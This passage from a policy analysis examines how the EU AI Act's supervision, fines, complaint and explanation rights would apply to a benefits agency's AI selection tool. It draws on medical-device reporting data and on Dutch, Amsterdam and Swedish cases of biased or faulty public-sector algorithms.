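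| Tool for judges from the model's maker | Authority named under Article 74(8) | The same authority, without interfering in judges' work |
| Tool that an EU agency uses | EDPS | EDPS |

### Why the agency stays under national supervision

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, limits the AI Office's exclusive powers to providers and to deployers that belong to the same undertaking. Recital 31 justifies these powers by the Commission's existing role as sole supervisor of general-purpose models. That reason does not cover the benefits agency, which makes neither the model nor the tool. To judge whether the agency trained its officials and suspended the tool in time, a regulator would need to consult the agency's files and national benefits law, which a national authority knows better than the AI Office does.

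The disadvantage is that each supervisor may see only part of the evidence. Suppose the upstream supplier buys the vendor. The AI Office can then obtain the vendor's replay tests, while the national authority can find out which applicants had to wait. If the AI Office needs access to the agency's data or system, the national authority must assist it. The national authority can ask the AI Office to investigate the vendor, but it must give reasons and send the request through its country's single point of contact. The AI Office must report major developments in the case without disclosing confidential information. The national authority may therefore have to judge the agency without seeing all the vendor's tests.

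The AI Office can also close a case by making the vendor's promises binding, such as a promise to run a replay test before every new model. It must publish the main content of such a decision, so the agency could check whether the vendor keeps its promises.

A ministry that trains its own general-purpose model and builds a benefits tool on it would be an exception. It would be the provider of both and the deployer of the tool, so the AI Office would supervise it in every role.

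National authorities still supervise systems for the administration of justice even if one company makes both the model and the system. Recital 31 refers generally to areas with "specific sectoral supervision". For the courts, the more important reason is probably judicial independence, since the AI Office is part of the Commission, which often appears before national judges as a party or an adviser. Even the national authority may not interfere when judges act in their judicial capacity. It could order the vendor to correct a program that invents precedents, but only a higher court could overturn a judgment based on an invented precedent.

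The exception for police and border forces is narrower, covering only systems that these authorities provide themselves. It is also badly drafted, because it applies to systems of law-enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions "insofar as" they fall under Article 74(6), which deals only with financial institutions. Read literally, it would exempt no ordinary police system. The legislators presumably meant the condition to apply only to financial institutions.

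### Eleven states with a final decision

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. *Who Oversees AI in the EU* (2025) found that a week before the deadline, 13 had not announced theirs and 21 had not submitted an implementing law. In November 2026, 16 of the 27 had still not met the requirement, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026), a Greek report based partly on Politico's work. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had named no authority, and the other ten had made only provisional decisions. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, has asked the Commission to take formal action against the 16.

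An agency in one of the six countries would currently have nobody to notify if it suspended a tool. In a country with many authorities, the agency has to find the right one. Euronews (2025) reported that Ireland has designated about 15. Each country must therefore choose one authority as its single point of contact. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Single Point of Contact* describes Germany's as the link to the Commission and other member states, and the Commission's page also describes it as a contact for the public.

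### Can a state fine its own agencies?

A company that breaches a deployer's duties under Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. Under Article 99(8), in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, each member state must "lay down rules on to what extent" public bodies can be fined. The corresponding GDPR clause lets states decide "whether and to what extent" to fine them. The AI Act's omission of "whether" is only weak evidence that states must allow some fines, since "to what extent" can include not at all. But Article 99(1) requires effective and dissuasive penalties for every operator, so a state that rules out fines needs another penalty that would deter agencies.

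Many states are still choosing their supervisors, so they are unlikely to have final rules on AI fines yet. Their choices on fines under the GDPR are the best available guide, although a state may decide differently for AI.

| State | Fines on public bodies under data protection law |
|---|---|
| Germany | None, unless the body competes with private companies |
| Spain | None for most public bodies; the supervisor declares the breach, orders corrections and can propose disciplinary action |
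| Ireland | Up to €1 million, unless the body acts as a business |
| Sweden | Up to 10 million kronor, roughly €0.9 million |
| Netherlands | The same maximum as for companies |

Critics usually object that such fines only move money from one public budget to another. If the agency pays €500,000 to the treasury, it can afford fewer staff, and applicants may wait even longer. The manager who ignored the problem loses nothing personally, so Spain's disciplinary route may be the better deterrent.

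A fine can still affect an agency's budget decisions if it is likely enough. Suppose the instructions for use require the monthly check of 50 unselected files, which takes one full-time official costing €60,000 a year. If skipping the check could bring a fine of €550,000, an agency that considered only its budget would do the check when the yearly chance of the fine was above 60,000 / 550,000, or about 11%. With a maximum fine of €100,000, the chance would have to be above 60%. A low maximum therefore works only with frequent inspections, which a new authority with few staff can hardly carry out. An order to stop using the tool may deter the agency more, because the agency would lose the tool's benefits at once.

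### Complaints and explanations

Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the market surveillance authority. The charity does not have to prove that the model changed, and it can complain in its own name, which helps clients who are afraid to challenge the office that pays their rent.

The authority must take the complaint into account, but Article 85 does not entitle the charity to a decision. The GDPR gives complainants stronger rights, because a data protection authority must inform them about progress within three months and they can go to court if it does not. Applicants who suspect that the tool has used their health data unfairly should therefore complain to both authorities. This is even more important until December 2027, because the agency's duties under Article 26 do not apply before then.

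The Commission has launched an online complaints tool and another for whistleblowers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The AI Office can act on complaints about the companies it supervises, but complaints about the agency go to the national authority. Applicants seldom know who made the underlying model, so the national authority is the safer choice for them, since it can ask the AI Office to examine the vendor.

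Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a public authority bases a decision about them on the output of an Annex III system, except a critical infrastructure system. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The authority must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

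A check that delays rent money for weeks can affect someone as much as a refusal, though the agency might object that choosing a file for a check is not yet a decision about the benefit. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR if a lender relies heavily on it. By analogy, the tool's selection could count as a decision if a check always follows. The GDPR's right to an explanation might then apply, and Article 86 would not, because it applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right.

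An explanation also has limits as evidence. If the agency tells an applicant that the tool found contradictory documents, the applicant still cannot tell whether the old model would have ignored the contradiction or whether other people with similar documents avoided a check.

### What equality bodies can obtain

Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can look for patterns across many cases. Article 77 gives them access to information and documents created or kept under the AI Act, if they need them for their work. Under the Omnibus, they get access through the market surveillance authority, which must hand over what it has and, where necessary, obtain the rest from the vendor or the agency without undue delay. The words "any information or documentation" are broad enough to include logs. A private charity has no such right of access, so it has to persuade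 an equality body to ask.

This route spares the agency several separate requests under the Act, but it makes the equality body depend on the market surveillance authority. If that authority has few staff or is reluctant to embarrass another part of government, the request may wait for months. Recital 36 preserves any powers the equality body has under other laws to ask the agency directly, though how much this helps depends on the country.

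If the documents are not enough to show whether someone breached fundamental rights law, Article 77(3) lets the equality body ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of the system. For the benefits tool, the test could replay applications from disabled and other applicants. The authority must involve the equality body closely and organise the test within a reasonable time. This is probably the most useful power in the article, because documents the vendor wrote before the model changed cannot show what the new model does. The equality body should ask the authority at the start to have both versions of the model preserved.

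### The register the public cannot read

Only the Commission and the authorities named under Article 74(8) can read the secure section of the EU database, where Article 49(4) requires systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control to be registered.

The secure entries also contain less information. The provider does not have to describe the system's input data and operating logic or include the instructions for use. The public authority gives its contact details and a link to the provider's entry, but omits the summaries of its impact assessments. Supervisors must therefore get this information elsewhere, for example from the full assessment the authority must submit under Article 27.

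Some secrecy is reasonable, because a smuggler who knew which documents a border system checks could prepare better forgeries. But this hardly justifies hiding that an asylum office uses AI to rate documents. A lawyer cannot look up whether the office has such a system, and a journalist cannot count how many countries use one. The asylum applicant should still learn of the system from the notice that Article 26(11) requires. An equality body that needs the entry for its work can request it through the market surveillance authority.

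When police, immigration or asylum authorities build such a system themselves, Article 78(3) lets them keep the technical documentation on their own premises. The supervisor can demand immediate access or a copy, but only staff with the right security clearance may see the documentation. A supervisor without cleared technical staff would therefore be unable to use its power to inspect the system.

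### Can one state body supervise another?

Sceptics argue that a public supervisor depends on the same government as the agency it inspects, because that government funds it and its staff may later want jobs there. Supporters reply that courts and audit offices also check governments, and that legal independence makes this possible. Data protection authorities have supervised public bodies for decades, and their record supports both sides.

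Data protection authorities sometimes act against powerful parts of their own state. In February 2021 the Swedish authority fined the police 2.5 million kronor for using the facial-recognition app Clearview AI. In December 2021 the Dutch authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million over its handling of childcare benefits. Among other things, the administration had used applicants' nationality in a system that automatically marked applications as risky. In April 2022 the Dutch authority fined the administration another €3.7 million over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters.

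The Dutch government had already resigned over the childcare benefits scandal in January 2021, eleven months before the first fine. The fine confirmed that the system was unlawful but came too late to protect the families. In Ireland, the data protection authority opened an inquiry into the Department of Social Protection's use of facial matching in July 2021. In June 2025 it fined the department €550,000 and gave it nine months to find a legal basis or stop. At that pace, if an inquiry into the benefits tool opened when its model changed in March 2029, the decision would come in early 2033.

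Orders against public authorities can also fail. In February 2023 Germany's federal data protection commissioner told the government's press office to close its Facebook page. German data protection law does not let the commissioner make an order against a public body take effect immediately, so the page stayed online while the press office challenged the order in court. The court ruled for the press office in July 2025. In January 2022 the EDPS ordered Europol, the EU's police agency, to delete data on people with no established link to a crime. Less than six months later, new legislation let Europol keep such data under certain conditions.

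These well-known cases do not show how often supervisors overlook or drop a problem. They also involve authorities whose independence EU law protects, so they are much weaker evidence that a ministry would supervise a benefits agency effectively. On the Commission's list, Ireland's contact point is a government minister, and Italy's is the national cybersecurity agency, which answers to the prime minister. Luxembourg's choice, its data protection commission, was still provisional when the Commission compiled the list.

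Other states could likewise put the independent authority that supervises AI in policing in charge of supervising benefits tools. That authority would need technical staff who can run a replay test, and few countries can afford such a team for every supervisor. France plans to pool experts from two state bodies, one for digital regulation and one for cybersecurity, to support all its AI supervisors, according to the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge.

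## What comparable duties have achieved in practice

The Act's duties for high-risk systems have no track record yet. The nearest evidence comes from medical devices, whose makers have long had to report faults, and from public bodies that used faulty algorithms before the Act applied to them. Neither matches the benefits tool exactly. Makers sell devices to hospitals much as the vendor sells its tool to agencies, but a hospital notices an injured patient more easily than an agency notices an unfair check. The public bodies made decisions like the agency's, but they built the software themselves or adapted someone else's formula.

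### Few reports about many medical devices

In the United States, medical device manufacturers must report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) any death or serious injury that their devices may have caused, and any malfunction that could cause either if it happened again. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) matched 823 AI-enabled devices with reports in MAUDE, the FDA's public database. It found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, an average of just over one per device.

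Most devices have no reports, and most of the reports concern two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood-sugar meter for home use. The paper attributes over 98% of reports to fewer than five devices, but in its own table the four largest product categories account for only 82%, so the real share is probably lower, though still high.

The number of reports about an AI medical device doesn't show how safe it is. Babic and colleagues point out that a doctor who finds a triage tool useless may ignore it instead of reporting it, and that a maker with many reports may just be more diligent than its competitors. Nobody can calculate a failure rate, because the database does not record how often people use each device. The date of the event is missing from 32% of the reports on AI devices, compared with 22% for medical devices in general, and without it nobody can link a fault to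 a software update.

Some faults are never reported because they are visible only across many patients. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease that only 30 of them have. No single prediction is clearly wrong, since a patient given an 80% chance may still be healthy. The benefits tool has the same problem, because none of the 260 selected applicants can tell that the old model would have selected only 200.

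The US duty is also broader than Article 73 of the AI Act in that makers must report malfunctions even if nobody was hurt, whereas a serious incident under the Act requires actual harm. Makers classified 91% of the reports as malfunctions, so incident reports under Article 73 may provide even less information than MAUDE does.

Article 88 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation would suit the benefits tool better. It requires makers to report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents if the increase could change the balance between a device's benefits and risks. The AI Act has no such duty to report trends. Babic and colleagues propose something similar for the United States, in the form of quarterly reports on major changes to a device's training data or to the conditions in which people use it.

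### What recalls add

Recalls show how often makers act on a fault. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched the FDA's recall database for 950 AI-enabled devices. Makers had recalled 60 of them a total of 182 times. Wrong diagnoses or measurements caused 109 of these recalls. Of all 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of the device's clearance for sale, about twice the share for all devices that the FDA clears by the same route.

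A vendor should therefore check a new tool most closely in its first months. The same probably applies to a new model in an old tool, although Lee and colleagues did not study updates. They also excluded software updates that the maker had not labelled as recalls. The vendor of the benefits tool would most likely fix a fault with an update like this, so a similar count of benefits tools would miss it.

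Devices without reported clinical testing had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker link between clinical studies and recalls. Makers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. But after the researchers adjusted for other features, the estimated risk of a recall within a year for a typical device was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the margins of error overlapped widely. Good testing before release may reduce later faults, but these studies do not prove it.

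Ren and colleagues also provide some evidence on surveillance in Europe. Under the Medical Device Regulation, makers must issue a safety notice when they correct a device in use. The researchers used a program to collect these notices from the websites of regulators in 18 European countries, including Switzerland and the United Kingdom. They found 179 notices on about 40 of the 903 AI-enabled devices in their sample. (The text gives 39 devices, the table 41.)

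By their count, makers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices in the United States, half of them within 15 months of authorisation. Of these, 22 appeared in neither MAUDE nor the European notices, so outsiders had no warning from either source. The makers may have found those faults through their own tests or through complaints that never became public. Makers recalled 8 of the 16 devices that appeared in both sources but only 2.7% of those that appeared in neither, so the public data were still useful where they existed.

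The sample included only devices with FDA authorisation, so it omits AI devices sold only in Europe and may include some that were never sold there. The notices also cover only the faults that makers decided to correct, so they cannot be used to estimate how many faults European surveillance misses.

### A Dutch probation tool with seven years of errors

The Dutch probation service advises prosecutors and courts on suspects and offenders. Its staff began using OxRec in 2018, an Oxford University formula that estimates a person's chance of reoffending from characteristics such as age, sex and drug use. In 2023 and 2024 they used it about 43,500 times a year.

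The Dutch justice inspectorate examined the tool in 2025, in its first investigation of algorithms. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026) reports that the inspectors read the program code, version history and design documents, and found three errors that had been there from the start. The software swapped the formulas for prisoners and people outside prison. It gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571. It also treated people detained for less than six months as not detained, which happened to cancel out the swap for that group.

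The service had also dropped two factors, migration background and severe mental illness, without recalculating the weights of the others. The inspectors simulated every possible combination of answers, with and without all these faults. For general reoffending, the faults put 21% of the combinations in the wrong risk category, and about two thirds of those were rated too low. Real people are not spread evenly over all combinations, so the share of real assessments affected could be higher or lower. If it was also 21%, the tool put roughly 9,000 assessments a year in the wrong category.

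The service had commissioned a study of the formula on Dutch offenders before relying on it, but never repeated the study and had too few software tests to catch the errors. Oxford's researchers had published the formula with all its weights, so anyone who recalculated a few prisoners' scores by hand could have noticed the swap.

Staff were unlikely to notice it from individual cases. They could not see the weights, and a training podcast compared their own judgement to tossing a coin. Their final assessment matched the tool's in 78% of cases, though nobody knows how often they would have reached the same conclusion without the tool.

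In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck had warned of a different problem, that the tool's neighbourhood score could stand in for ethnicity. The service and the responsible minister rejected the criticism, and for five years the service did nothing to measure possible discrimination.

The inspectors told the service's management about their first findings in July 2025. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn and stopped using the tool on 12 February 2026, according to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026). The service had warned the inspectors that stopping would seriously disrupt its work. Staff then continued with their usual questionnaire and asked a colleague to review their assessments. A fallback plan might have made the seven-month delay much shorter.

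The ministry regrets the errors but says it is impossible to establish whether they changed any advice or sentence, because a human judgement cannot be reconstructed afterwards. If the benefits agency kept its logs, it could answer part of that question by identifying the people whom only the new model had selected.

The case is only partly comparable. OxRec is a fixed formula whose errors had been present since its launch, so comparing one month with the next would not have revealed them. It is also disputed whether the tool is AI. The service argued that it was not, because it does not keep learning in use, but the inspectorate considers it a high-risk AI system that will have to meet most of the Act's requirements from August 2030. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* (Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, 2026) uses the tool as an example to explore where traditional statistics ends and AI begins.

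### Amsterdam tests its own model

Amsterdam's Smart Check is much closer to the benefits tool. It scored welfare applications and sent suspicious ones to an investigator. The city wanted it to reduce the number of investigations, increase the share that were justified, and show less bias than caseworkers. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports, reconstructs what happened from the city's code, documents and test results.

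The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the files it selected, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly selected people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The city changed the weight of different groups in the training data, and most of this gap disappeared.

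From June to August 2023, the city piloted the corrected model on all new applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly selecting Dutch applicants more often than foreign ones. It also wrongly selected women 22% more often than men. The number of investigations rose, while the chance that an investigation was justified hardly changed. In late November the city announced that it was shelving the project.

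The city found the problem because it had investigation results broken down by group and had decided beforehand which measure of fairness to use. The original model wrongly selected 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch applicants. Among the applicants it selected, however, the selection was wrong for 33% of the non-Dutch and 40% of the Dutch. The city used the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. An official using the second measure could have called the same model biased against Dutch people.

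The same corrected model looked fair in tests before the pilot but unfair on live applications. The benefits agency should therefore also check live results after a new model passes its replay test. During the pilot, the model completely replaced the caseworkers' selection, so Amsterdam could no longer compare the two methods. A control sample would have allowed that comparison.

When the journalists asked for further tests, the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results, an example of how even a careful public body can lose track of which data and settings it used.

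Few agencies seem to have done as much testing. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately selected vulnerable groups, and the French benefits agency CNAF said it had never audited its model for bias.

### A Swedish inquiry that ended without an answer

The Swedish Social Insurance Agency introduced a machine-learning system in 2013 to choose benefit recipients for fraud checks. In November 2024, Lighthouse Reports (2024) and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published an investigation of the system. According to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, they found that it wrongly selected women, people with foreign backgrounds, people on low incomes and people without degrees more often than others. They also found that it was poor at identifying men and rich people who had committed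 fraud. The selected cases alone could not have shown this, because they do not include the people the system missed.

The agency replied that the system fully complied with Swedish law. In February 2025 the government said in a written answer to the Swedish parliament that it assumed the agency was applying the law correctly (Riksdagen, 2025).

The data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025 into the checks on parents who stay at home with sick children. The agency answered on 5 September that it had withdrawn the risk profile just over a month earlier. In November IMY closed the case without deciding whether the system had been lawful, because the processing it had meant to examine had stopped, according to its *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025). The inquiry therefore gave no ruling to parents whom the profile had wrongly selected, and no guidance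 to other agencies on what the law allows.

The agency told Computer Weekly that it had stopped using the profile so that it could assess compliance with the AI Act, and that it now received absence data from employers. If so, the Act influenced a public body long before the high-risk duties applied. But the agency was also under pressure from journalists and a supervisory authority, so its explanation is weak evidence that the Act caused it to stop.

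Sweden's national audit office, Riksrevisionen (2026), examined how seven state agencies prevent ethnic discrimination and concluded that they mostly react to events and do too little to identify risks in advance. It also found that supervision by the equality ombudsman had no clear effect on their work. The audit covers discrimination in general, not only by algorithms, but it suggests that an equality body's new right to request documents under the AI Act will not be enough by itself.

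### What the registers contain

The Netherlands has a public register in which government bodies describe their algorithms. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that 70 central government organisations had listed 433 AI systems for its survey, only about 5% of which were in the register. No law required registration, and some of the systems were experiments, so this figure does not measure breaches of a duty.

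None of the probation service's four risk-assessment tools was in the register when the inspectorate examined them in 2025. Yet the inspectors found 97 published court judgments that mentioned OxRec and 65 that mentioned STATIC-99R, a tool for sexual offences. The ministry says that the high-risk AI systems and other influential algorithms it uses have been registered since the end of 2025. Complete registration depends on each organisation recognising which of its systems qualify, and the probation service did not think OxRec was AI.

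Register entries can also be out of date. The City of Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check still describes the pilot as under way, although the city shelved it in 2023.

The Act's own database should be more complete and more current, because a public authority may not use a high-risk system that is missing from it and providers must state whether a system is still in service. But the Dutch experience suggests that someone will have to check the entries, since an agency gains little from updating the description of a tool it no longer uses.

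### Who found the fault?

| Case | Who found it | Evidence | From first use to discovery | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OxRec | Inspectorate | Code, version history and simulations | About 7 years | Pause about 7 months after the first warning |
| Smart Check | The city | Investigation results by group | Less than 6 months | The city shelved it at the end of that period |
| Swedish risk profile | Journalists | Selections and errors by group | Up to 11 years | Withdrawal about 8 months after publication |

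The Swedish fault may have appeared after the system was introduced, since the agency could have changed the profile after 2013. Even so, delays this long would be a serious problem for the benefits agency. If the new model caused 60 needless checks a month and nobody noticed for seven years, about 5,000 people would be checked needlessly.

Amsterdam is the best evidence for requiring public bodies to monitor their own systems. Only the city had the results of the investigations, and it acted on them without being ordered to. But the probation service and the Swedish agency also had the necessary information and did not find or acknowledge the fault themselves. Holding the data is not enough if no one is assigned to examine it, or if managers are free to dismiss the result.

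The medical recalls give some support to making the provider responsible for a system throughout its life, because makers corrected devices that had no warnings in the public databases. However, in Ren and colleagues' data, the most common problem among recalled devices was how people used them, which a maker can hardly discover without its customers. The three public cases add little evidence on this point, since none involved a separate vendor responsible for the finished system.

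The OxRec case modestly supports imposing duties on the upstream supplier, because the inspectors could prove the errors only because Oxford's researchers had published the weights. But none of the cases involves a supplier that replaced a model without notice. The closest evidence on that is still what OpenAI and Anthropic have published about their own faults.

The cases support keeping the cheapest checks compulsory for everyone more than they support postponing all checks. Supporters of lighter duties can point out that Amsterdam spent years on careful testing that a small town could not afford, and ended up with no usable tool. But applicants in Amsterdam were better off without a tool that produced more investigations for little gain, and the check that would have exposed OxRec's swapped formulas costs almost nothing.

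Three cases can't show how often each party finds a fault, and these three are not a random sample. Journalists look for large and controversial systems, and inspectors publish their reports. A vendor that repairs its software or an agency that keeps its findings to itself may leave no public trace. An assessment by the British welfare department in February 2024 found significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality in a system that selected benefit claims for checks. According to Computer Weekly, it became public through a freedom of information request. Agencies may therefore find more faults themselves than the known cases suggest.
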